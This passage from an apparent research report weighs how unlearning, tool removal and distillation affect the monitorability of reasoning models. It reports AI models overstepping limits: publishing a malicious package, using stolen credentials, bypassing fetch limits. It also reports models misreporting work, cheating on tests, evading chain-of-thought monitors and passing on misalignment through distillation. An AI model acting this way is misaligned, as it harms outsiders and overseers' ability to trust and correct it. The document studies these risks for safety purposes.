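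That is still a large share of the cost of a new model. But many developers already use distillation to make cheaper versions of their models, and for them, adding an unlearning step first would cost relatively little. The quality of the new network depends on the unlearned model it copies. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the original model with 62% accuracy on the arithmetic it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on the arithmetic it was supposed to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a better method. The copy of the RMU model was correspondingly weaker.

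Lee and colleagues' small language and arithmetic models did not write chains of thought. But if a developer trained a new network to copy a reasoning model that still leaked a fifth of the relevant reasoning, the copy would presumably learn the dangerous facts from that text. Scrambled reasoning would be no better to train on, because the copy would learn to write gibberish.

### Who can change the weights

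How long a removal lasts depends largely on who can train the model further. Users of a closed model normally can't, unless the provider offers to do it for them. For these models, RMU or a filter such as REDaCT may be enough to stop people who ask direct questions, but indirect questions and reasoning that leaks the information remain weak points. With an open-weight model, anyone can leave out the REDaCT filter or undo ordinary unlearning with a few steps of training. Filtering the training data and distilling the model after unlearning are both much harder to undo, but at the model sizes tested so far, someone with the right data could reverse the filtering for less than $100.

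These are also the two methods with good evidence that they reduce what a model can do, and neither needs to interfere with how it writes. A filtered model can reason about viruses in plain words but makes more mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, scrambling the reasoning removed most of the visible leakage without lowering accuracy on the hazardous questions. They did not test whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

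Readable reasoning helps developers check whether unlearning has worked. Maharjan and Liu could see that Qwen3-8B still knew who Musk was because it wrote his name in its reasoning. A developer who plans to erase leaking reasoning should first run the indirect and relearning tests, while the text can still reveal what the model remembers. Repeating the tests afterwards would help show whether anything besides the text has changed.

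## Does taking tools away reduce risk, and what does it do to the record?

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a network. A developer can also leave the network unchanged and limit what it can access by taking away its tools. A language model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search query or a short program. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. Without that software, the request has no effect, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

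Search gives a model information it never learned. Code execution gives exact results for calculations too long for a single forward pass. Files let an agent keep notes and resume work later, and network access lets it act on other people's computers.

### Withholding, narrowing and isolating

Whoever deploys a model can restrict a tool in several ways:

- Withholding a tool means not connecting it at all. A model with no network access can't send an email.
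- Narrowing a tool's permissions means keeping it but limiting its use, for instance by letting the model read files but not change them, or open only the websites on a list.
- Isolating a tool means running it in a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from real systems. The model can run any command it likes, and the effects stay inside.

Withholding is the easiest to get right, because narrowing relies on rules that the model may get around, and isolation relies on someone having closed every outside connection.

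### How much tools add

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives some idea of how much a model's performance depends on the software around it. On a set of programming tasks in late 2024, agents with the best software had an average success rate almost 40% higher than the best model in a basic setup, though the difference later shrank. The basic setup was already a simple agent, so the comparison measures the effect of better tools, not the effect of having tools at all.

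AISI's cyber evaluations have the same limitation. In early 2023, models could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they could do the same with tasks that would take an expert over an hour. But these figures compare newer models with older ones, so they don't show how much of the ability would disappear without the tools.

In biology, models with web search and specialist software could find DNA sequences in online databases, even when the instructions named neither the sequences nor where to look. Without internet access, a model would have to recall the sequences. But much of the help models give doesn't depend on search. Non-experts who used a leading model to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet.

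The programming tests by Sun and colleagues come closer to a before-and-after comparison. After the researchers removed the official solutions and blocked most internet access, GPT-5.6-sol solved fewer tasks at its highest effort setting, but it still tried to cheat by looking up answers on most tasks.

### What happened when models could reach the internet

Several incidents in 2026 show how much the harm a model does depends on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of released models. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer includes internet access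 in its cyber tests as standard.

In four other incidents, which Anthropic assessed in September, the models were supposed to be isolated. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment. In one of them, Mythos 5 found a disposable email service, registered an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic believes none of the four would have happened if the isolation had worked.

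Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers milder cases, some of them on US government websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it should not have, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, which shows how restricting a tool can fail. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

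Cutting a model's internet connection protects outsiders but makes tests harder to interpret. When Anthropic rebuilt the PyPI scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. A developer can't easily tell from such a test whether a model would hold back on the real internet, which is the most important thing to know before giving it access.

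Isolation can fail, so it also needs a second check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### One calculation, three records

Tools also change what an overseer can check afterwards. In the repeated squaring example used earlier to explain reasoning inside the network, the calculation starts with 3, and each step squares the latest result, divides by 1,007 and keeps the remainder. A user asks for the 1,000th result, which is 492.

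A model with a code tool can write and run a short loop. The log then contains the program and its output, and anyone can rerun the program. The model's own reasoning might be a single sentence.

Without the tool, the model can write out the steps, and a reader can check any of them. Mistakes are more likely, because a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting all 1,000 right. It might do better by noticing that the 14th result is 81, the same as the second. From there the results repeat every 12 steps, so the 1,000th equals the fourth. A reader can follow that argument too, and would learn more from it than from the loop about how the model solved the problem.

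If the model can't run code or write out its steps, the record contains only its answer, 492. Someone with a computer can check whether that number is correct, but can't tell from the record whether the model spotted the repetition internally, remembered the answer or guessed.

An overseer loses little information when a model's code tool is removed, provided the model still reasons in writing. A deployer who removes both the tool and the written reasoning for safety gets a weaker model and almost no record of what it did.

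Software outside the model produces the tool log, which gives it one clear advantage over written reasoning. Penalising a model's thoughts can teach it to leave an intention out of its reasoning, but the log will still list the file the model opened, as long as the model can't edit the log. But a log rarely shows why the model acted. For example, a command that lists every file containing the word "password" could be part of a security check or a theft.

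Logs are also easier to search. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access.

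### When the reasoning misdescribes the tools

Taking a tool away doesn't stop a model from claiming to have used it. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 described running code it had no means to run. A user who doesn't know which tools the model has could easily believe such a claim. The provider can disprove it by checking the log and finding no record of the tool being used.

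Halstead and Westover describe a related problem in o3-mini. They asked it for the result of a program and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. Models sometimes claim to have finished a task that was beyond them, and it is often unclear whether they are mistaken or deceptive. Halstead and Westover write that with certain difficult requests of this kind, a reasoning model's chain of thought frequently reveals that the deception is intentional. A log couldn't reveal this, since it would show only that no program ran.

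More recent evidence concerns how a model interprets its tools' output. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this as evidence of what the model believed, and in July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's words.

Because the tool outputs were stored, Anthropic could show each one to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system. Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the transcript after editing the evidence. Stronger hints that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

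Anthropic tested new monitors that read the chain of thought. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one, because the same reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Anthropic ran these tests after it knew what had happened, so the results may overstate how well the successful monitors work. But the tests show that legible reasoning can make a monitor less likely to raise an alarm.

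### Influences that arrive through a tool

Tools bring in text as well as carry out actions, and models seem less open about being influenced by that text. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduced FACE-Eval, a test that Lewis-Lim and colleagues also used on shortened reasoning. The test gives a model a question with no single right answer, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, notes or browsing history. The test places the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

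One model then judges whether the answer follows the user's preference, and separately whether the reasoning states a decision to adapt to it. A passing mention isn't enough. The main measure is

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.50 × 0.40) follow the preference without the reasoning stating the decision.

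All 15 open-weight models tested stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a user message, with the unrecorded share 3 to 21 percentage points higher. Across all 15, answers followed the preference 58% of the time when the user's message stated it outright and 43% when the model had to infer it from a tool's output, so the gap doesn't simply reflect greater obedience to tools. The models also reasoned less openly from raw material than from summaries, even when they rated both as equally clear.

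Telling models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap between how open they were about tools and about user messages in seven models, and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about the user's messages. More reasoning effort reduced unrecorded influence in the two gpt-oss models but not consistently in others.

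Gema, Rajani and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-luna monitor the largest model from each of eight families. They scored it by how often it ranked an answer that adapted to the user above one that didn't, where guessing gives 0.50. It scored 0.71–0.73 with the full transcript. Including the reasoning added 0.01–0.02 over the rest of the transcript when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when it came through a tool. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, the reasoning added 0.020–0.027 in both cases.

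The transcript still contains the emails that the model read, so an overseer can see what might have influenced it, but the transcript often contains no statement that the emails did. A deployer who replaces a search tool with documents that users paste into their messages might therefore get somewhat more open reasoning, but this is a guess from a simple setup. The researchers wrote each tool call in advance, so the models never decided to look anything up. Adapting to a preference also takes little thought, and the results could differ on tasks where a model needs to write out its reasoning.

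### The comparison that is missing

Neither FACE-Eval nor Anthropic's assessments compare how well a monitor does on the same tasks when the model has a tool and when it doesn't. FACE-Eval varies where a piece of text arrives, and all the agents in Anthropic's assessments had tools.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) come nearest, though they measured faithfulness and used no monitor. They had 12 open models fill in an intermediate structure, such as a grading checklist, and give the result that follows from it. They then edited the structure and checked whether the result changed to match. On a test of tracing a program's steps, Qwen3-32B's answer matched its own trace 66% of the time, but only 24% of the time did it both match that trace and, after the edit, match the edited one. The model was apparently working out the answer from the program rather than from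 the trace.

When the models instead passed the structure to a tool that computed the result, the difference between the two figures fell below three percentage points in most cases. Part of that improvement is automatic, because a model can't override a result that the tool calculates. Still, deployers who want a written checklist to determine a decision can have software compute the decision from it. Taking that tool away would make the checklist a less reliable guide to how the model decided.

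Somov and colleagues turned off reasoning in the Qwen3 models, so their results may not apply to models that reason at length. To test monitorability directly, researchers could give a reasoning model the same tasks, including some on which it could cheat, with and without a code tool, and score monitors that read the log, the reasoning or both. The model would have to be able to finish the tasks with or without the tool. Otherwise, a monitor might seem to do better without the tool only because the model had failed.

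## Is a smaller or distilled model easier to monitor?

Taking away a tool leaves the model as capable as before, but a deployer can also replace the model with a smaller one, which costs less to run and may be less able to do harm. There is also an argument that it would be easier to monitor. A larger network does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning internally. A smaller network that reaches the same answer has to spread the work over more tokens, which a monitor can read.

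The argument is weaker than the difference in size suggests, because depth limits unwritten reasoning, and in the Gemma 3 figures depth grows much more slowly than size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, probably have less depth than ordinary ones. A small model may also be worse at using written reasoning, in which case extra text would be less useful to a monitor.

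### The size experiment

OpenAI tested the effect of size in its December 2025 evaluation. It trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, making the networks deeper and wider as compute increased. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks.

Larger models solve more problems at any effort setting, so a comparison at equal effort would not have separated the effect of size from that of ability. The researchers therefore ran every model at many levels of effort and compared monitorability where the models had the same average pass rate on three benchmarks of science, maths and programming. In general, a smaller model at high effort could match a larger one at low effort, and the smaller model was easier to monitor.

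The smaller model used more computing power in total, which is a form of monitorability tax. A developer can pay this tax in compute or in capability, depending on the alternative, as these invented figures show:

| Option | Tokens per task | Cost per token | Total cost | Tasks solved | Monitorability (g-mean²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 70% | 0.55 |
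| Large model, more effort | 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 76% | 0.62 |
| Small model, high effort | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 70% | 0.75 |

Choosing the smaller model takes an extra 10,000 units of compute per task if the developer would otherwise run the large model at low effort. If the developer would spend 20,000 units per task either way, the smaller model solves a share of tasks six percentage points lower than the large model would. OpenAI describes its own trade as a slight loss of capability for far more monitorability.

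The small model is also slower. In the example, it writes 20 times as many tokens as the large model at low effort, so even if it wrote each token five times as fast, it would take four times as long. OpenAI did not account for this delay.

The study also trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be chance. That may be why the medium-sized model differed noticeably from the others. The capability benchmarks covered the same subjects as the training, and the trade-off could be worse on unfamiliar tasks. The small models learned to reason through their own reinforcement learning, so the result may not hold for models that learned by distillation.

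Training such a model also takes a lot of compute. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* argues that reinforcement learning improves a model much less per unit of compute than pretraining does, so getting a small model to match a large one by reasoning at length would take far more compute than training the large one. Some steps, such as recalling a fact, are also more efficient inside the network than in writing.

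Karthik and colleagues propose keeping the larger model and training it to stop at an earlier layer when the next token is easy to predict. In a first test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a moderate setting skipped 6.4% of the layers and lowered a coherence score from 8.9 to 7.5 out of 10. The most aggressive setting skipped 22.4%, but the score fell to 1.1. They had not yet tested whether stopping early moves real reasoning into the text.

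### Whether a small model uses what it writes

A long chain of thought helps a monitor less if the answer doesn't depend on it. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, measured this dependence with a puzzle in which every correct step is known. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model tracks them through a series of swaps, writing out the arrangement after each one. Swapping boxes 1 and 2, for example, gives B, A, C, D. Xin then changed one written arrangement to a wrong one, such as B, A, D, C, and let the model continue. If the model relies on its text, its final answer should reflect the error.

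The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered step 18% of the time. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did so 85% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter model almost always did. Gemma and Llama models showed the same trend. Much of the difference came from competence, since a model that loses track of the boxes can't carry an error forward correctly either. Even on problems where the smallest model had got the earlier steps right, though, it followed the change only 44% of the time.

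When small models departed from their text, they mostly made new mistakes rather than working out the right answer without writing it down. No model returned to the correct sequence in more than 6% of cases. The text is still a poor guide for a monitor trying to predict what comes next.

Xin also made the models answer without writing any steps. With four or more swaps, every model competent at the task did no better than chance. With two swaps, accuracy rose from 9% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 58% for the largest. As models get larger, they seem to stop needing written steps on short problems first, as the argument for small models predicts. This would also explain why the earlier studies of ordinary tasks that Xin reviews often found that larger models depend less on their reasoning, since a large model can do many of those tasks without writing any steps.

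These results point to a range of useful sizes, in which the model is small enough to need its written reasoning for the task and competent enough to follow it. That range depends on the task, and Xin's largest model had only 14 billion parameters.

A model can depend on its written reasoning without disclosing there everything that influenced its answer, and size seems to matter little for disclosure. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models questions with hints towards a wrong answer, and measured how often they acknowledged the hints they followed. The number of parameters used per token explained only about 7% of the variation between models. Two models with 32 billion parameters acknowledged hints in 56.3% and 81.0% of cases. The smallest model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, wrote the longest reasoning, with a median of 3,818 tokens, but acknowledged only 56.9% of hints. GPT-OSS-120B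 wrote a median of 951 tokens and acknowledged 84.9%.

The 12 models differ in training as well as size, so Young's comparison can't isolate the effect of either. The results also depend heavily on the scoring method, and a second method raised one model's figure from 68.3% to 98.9%. But models of equal size differ enough that a deployer shouldn't assume a model is open about its reasoning just because it is small.

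*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that on five of six tasks, 74–88% of the steps written by OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary for its answer, while most steps written by many other leading models were not. It also attributes this difference to training, specifically reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Small models do have one advantage for monitoring that doesn't depend on how much they write. In OpenAI's controllability tests, they were generally less able than larger models to change their reasoning on request.

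### Three kinds of distillation

Most small reasoning models learn as "students" from a larger model, called the "teacher". What a student writes depends on which part of the teacher's output it copies.

In the standard method, which *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, the teacher produces reasoning and an answer for each question, and the student learns to reproduce both:

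loss = −log P(reasoning, answer | question)

P is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's text, so the loss falls as the student becomes more likely to reproduce that text. Students trained this way tend to reason at length, including where the teacher's reasoning was unnecessarily long.

A developer can also leave out the reasoning and train only on answers:

loss = −log P(answer | question)

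The student then has to find its own way from question to answer, which works for simple skills but not well for long calculations. This kind of training can also fail when the aim is safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three small models on a teacher's refusals, and attempts to get around their safety training succeeded more often. Using only simple refusals made two of the three safer, so the choice of examples was part of the problem, but all three still became worse at school maths problems.

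The third kind trains a model to do internally what it used to write. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, start with a model that has learned to write out every step, then delete the steps a little at a time while training continues. The model is in effect its own student. To multiply 12 by 34, it first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. In the actual data the digits run backwards, which makes them easier to predict, so the working is

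8 4 + 0 6 3

and the answer is 8 0 4. At the next stage, the training examples leave out the first 8, and the model has to produce the rest without it. Then the 4 goes, then the plus sign, and after six stages the model goes straight from the question to 8 0 4. At each stage, the loss covers only the reasoning that is left:

loss = −log P(remaining reasoning, answer | question)

By the end, no reasoning is left and the loss is the same as for training on answers alone, but the results are very different. The table shows accuracy on multiplying two nine-digit numbers and on school maths problems.

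| Model and task | Writes its steps | Steps gradually removed | Trained without steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, multiplication | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, school maths | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, school maths | 74% | 31% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B, school maths | 68% | 51% | 38% |

During training, written steps show the model which partial results to compute, and during use, they store those results. A network with enough layers can store partial results in its internal state instead, but it is unlikely to learn which ones it needs from answers alone. Removing the steps gradually lets the model learn what to compute before it has to work without them. Deleting them too quickly made the training less successful.

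GPT-2 Small has only 117 million parameters, and it wrote about 246 tokens of working for a nine-digit multiplication. After the training, it wrote none of them and answered 11 times as fast. A developer who measured accuracy and speed would see a much faster model with almost no loss of accuracy. A monitor could still check the product, but the text would no longer show which method the model had used.

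The method barely helped Phi-3, and GPT-2 Small could not learn to do all the steps of eleven-digit multiplication internally. The method also suits multiplication better than it would suit repeated squaring, because a network can compute many of the partial products in parallel. An earlier version, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a student model on a teacher model's internal states and raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on five-digit multiplication without written steps from 2% to 96%.

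These models are old and small, but they show that training can greatly raise a small network's no-CoT capability on a chosen task. The model then no longer needs to write out its reasoning for that task, which was what made it attractive to an overseer.

### What a student learns about refusing

The best-studied distilled models are the ones DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples of R1's output, without reinforcement learning. R1 had safety training with 106,000 prompts that people had labelled safe or unsafe, but Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found no record of similar training for the distilled models.

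In tests in Chinese, distillation reduced safety slightly. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six distilled models with the original models DeepSeek had made them from. Distillation lowered accuracy at identifying risky content by 2.17%, and two measures of refusal by 1.29% and 4.93%. Further safety training raised accuracy to 83.12%, above the original models' 76.17%.

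A student's decision to comply can depend on how its reasoning begins, which is more worrying for monitoring than the average rate. Yamaguchi and colleagues picked requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning. They then fixed the first sentence of the reasoning and let the model write the rest 15 times. When asked for help with identity theft, the 8-billion-parameter student refused every time if its reasoning began with the thought that "someone is asking me how to" do this, but complied almost every time, with an average score of 0.98 out of 1, if it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do it.

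The same openings had nearly the same effect on another model distilled from R1, built from a different base model, so both probably learned the association from R1's text. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules, the outcome was usually settled more gradually. The distilled models had learned to write text that looks like deliberation, but on these requests a slight difference in the opening words largely determined the outcome. A monitor can use the opening as an early warning, though the reasoning that follows may contain little of what determined the outcome.

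Training a student model on safe responses doesn't automatically make it safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained students on R1's safe responses, including the reasoning, and attacks on the students still often succeeded. Although R1's answers were safe, much of the reasoning behind them contained risky patterns, such as a lack of safety awareness. Filtering out every risky example would have left only 6.6% of the data.

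### Faithfulness in a borrowed style

The students copy the structure of R1's reasoning too. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models usually move between possible solutions more like their teacher than like the model they started from. Small students sometimes copy this structure without using it to solve the problem. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes models that repeat themselves or keep reconsidering until they reach their length limit without answering.

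But the reasoning that distilled models write does affect their answers. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, asked models for an answer before and after reasoning on multiple-choice questions about common sense, law-school logic and science. The distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning. The distilled models also started out less certain, and their confidence often rose sharply near the end of the reasoning.

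By the test of dependence, these students look easier to monitor than the others, but a second test gave a less favourable result. When the question contained a misleading cue, such as a professor's opinion, the two smaller students often wrote reasoning that moved them step by step to the suggested answer without acknowledging the cue. The models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes did acknowledge it, even though they were already highly confident in the suggested answer before they wrote anything.

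A monitor could therefore do well at finding how a distilled model reasoned its way to an answer, but could miss an outside influence on that answer. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the result might be different on a long project.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the teacher's text before training on it won't necessarily show what the student will learn. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning (published in *Nature* in 2026), in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated data. In one experiment, described in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), Cloud's team told a teacher that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a student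 on the rest. The student then named the teacher's favourite animal more often than a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers. Misaligned behaviour also spread this way, including through chains of thought.

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect in open models and extended it to politicians. A Qwen model named Donald Trump as its favourite in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured him, compared with about 0.06% after training on ordinary numbers. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and a few animals became less popular. The researchers' classifier, trained to distinguish ordinary numbers from those of a teacher that favoured pandas, did barely better than chance.

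Other 2026 studies reach different conclusions about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a training method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those used in training.

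Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal learning when training all the weights of a small model, so the effect doesn't require LoRA. They also tested students that differed from their teachers. They counted a run as positive if the student's preference was stronger than every comparison student's, and measured how much the preference had risen.

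| Teacher and student | Positive runs | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (160M and 410M parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is usually slight, although the largest rise between models of different sizes was 44.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models for three animals. These results are fairly reassuring for a developer who distils a large model into a smaller one. The risk is greatest when teacher and student start from the same weights, as when a company trains a new version of a model on an earlier version's output.

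Distillation can pass on harmful traits as well as trivial ones such as a favourite animal. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made a teacher misaligned and used it to train a student from the same original model on harmless prompts. The student became misaligned even when it wrote all the training text itself and the teacher only scored its tokens. This method transferred more misalignment than training on the teacher's own answers did. Training with an aligned teacher could reverse the misalignment. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the content of the training text.

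Rewording the text is not a dependable defence, because students in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) often still acquired the trait from paraphrased data. In the same paper, a modified training method reduced the transfer through both numbers and chains of thought, and students kept most of what they learned about maths. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identified and prevented transfer in its tests without harming performance. Both papers tested simple preferences, so it is unclear how well their methods would stop a trait that a developer doesn't know to look for.

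### When a smaller model lowers risk

The time-horizon curve from the discussion of unwritten reasoning can distinguish the cases. Suppose the no-CoT horizon is 30 minutes for a large model and 2 minutes for a small one, with k equal to 1. The table shows how often each would complete a harmful task without writing anything.

| Time a person needs | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 67% |
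| 10 minutes | 75% | 17% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 0.4% |

Neither model gets far on the eight-hour task without writing out its reasoning. If the large model can finish the task by reasoning at length and the small one can't, the small model poses less risk because it is less capable. That benefit doesn't depend on a monitor, but the developer has to confirm it by trying hard to get the small model to succeed, with long reasoning and good tools. Distillation reduces the benefit, because copying a teacher's reasoning is meant to keep as much of the teacher's ability as possible.

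The small model's greater openness matters most for tasks like the ten-minute one. Both models might manage it with written reasoning, but usually only the small one needs to write its reasoning out. OpenAI's smaller models were easier to monitor at equal capability in this situation. The benefit lasts only as long as the developer lets the model reason at length and pays for the extra tokens. Running the small model at low effort to save money would give up much of the benefit.

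The small model succeeds at the one-minute task two times out of three without writing out its reasoning, so its size provides little protection of either kind. Size also provides little protection on a longer task once the model has been trained to do the necessary steps internally, as GPT-2 Small was for multiplication. A smaller size doesn't help against a bad habit that the student learned from its teacher, either, if acting on the habit takes little reasoning.

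A developer can find out which case applies by running the small model on the same tasks with reasoning on and off, before and after distillation. If its accuracy without reasoning rises sharply after distillation, the model has learned to solve the tasks without written reasoning, no matter how much it still writes.

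## Can lost legibility be recovered?

A developer who has restricted a model's reasoning may be able to restore some legibility for monitors without lifting the restriction. The developer could train the model again so that its reasoning reveals more about what the model is going to do, question the model after it has answered, or read its internal state when the text reveals too little.

### A reward for informative reasoning

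Ordinary training shapes reasoning to produce a good answer, while a monitor uses that reasoning to predict other aspects of the model's behaviour. Anwar and colleagues point out that reasoning good enough to produce the answer can lack the information the monitor needs, or even mislead the monitor. They cite a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning noted that the tools for a coding task were missing and often discussed admitting this, but the model could still present unverified work as finished.

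Nobody can list in advance every kind of misbehaviour that a monitor might need to find. Anwar and colleagues therefore reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, whatever that output is. The training software samples several responses to the same prompt. For each one, it compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all the sampled reasoning texts:

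rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here x is the prompt, zᵢ and oᵢ are the reasoning and output of response i, |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens, n is the number of responses, and π is the probability the model assigns.

Suppose a customer asks whether a product has a known defect, and the model samples one response that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". If each answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other response's reasoning, its average probability is 0.5 and each response earns log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the reasoning in both responses is so vague that each answer has a probability of 0.5 after either one, both responses earn log(0.5/0.5) = 0.

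The average reward could rise just because already informative reasoning became slightly more so. To prevent this, the method caps each prompt's rewards at about their 75th percentile. The most informative responses then all receive the same reward, and training concentrates on the rest.

The reward also has a loophole. It measures only whether the text predicts the output, so a model that wrote "I will be honest" before every lie and "I will lie" before every honest answer would score as well as one that meant what it wrote. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can move away from those of the original model. They measure the change with the chi-squared divergence:

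χ² = sum over outputs of (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

If "yes" and "no" were equally likely after a certain text and "yes" rises to 0.6, the divergence is 0.01/0.5 + 0.01/0.5 = 0.04. If "yes" rises to 0.9, the divergence is 0.64, which exceeds the limit of 0.4 used in two of the experiments. The model can freely change what it writes, but it is penalized for changing how a given text affects what comes next. No monitor is used in training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

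### Compressing a model, then repairing it

Anwar and colleagues first compressed GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning by training the model for 200 steps with a length penalty. The penalty applied only when every sampled response to a question was correct, and only to responses longer than the median. They then retrained the model with their own method. GPT-5.6-luna graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and from 0 to 4 for coverage, and the monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two grades.

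The table shows the median number of reasoning tokens, followed by the score. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, and AIME is a maths competition.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 881 / 3.794 | 258 / 3.958 | 2,646 / 3.869 |
| Compressed for 100 steps | 367 / 3.617 | 115 / 3.910 | 1,583 / 3.734 |
| Compressed for 200 steps | 261 / 3.480 | 89 / 3.872 | 1,255 / 3.628 |
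| Compressed for 200 steps, then retrained | 384 / 3.657 | 119 / 3.908 | 1,637 / 3.685 |

On GPQA-Diamond, retraining recovered 56.3% of the lost score and kept 80.2% of the token savings ((881 − 384) / (881 − 261) ≈ 0.802). It recovered 42.4% of the lost score on MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on AIME, and kept most of the token savings on both.

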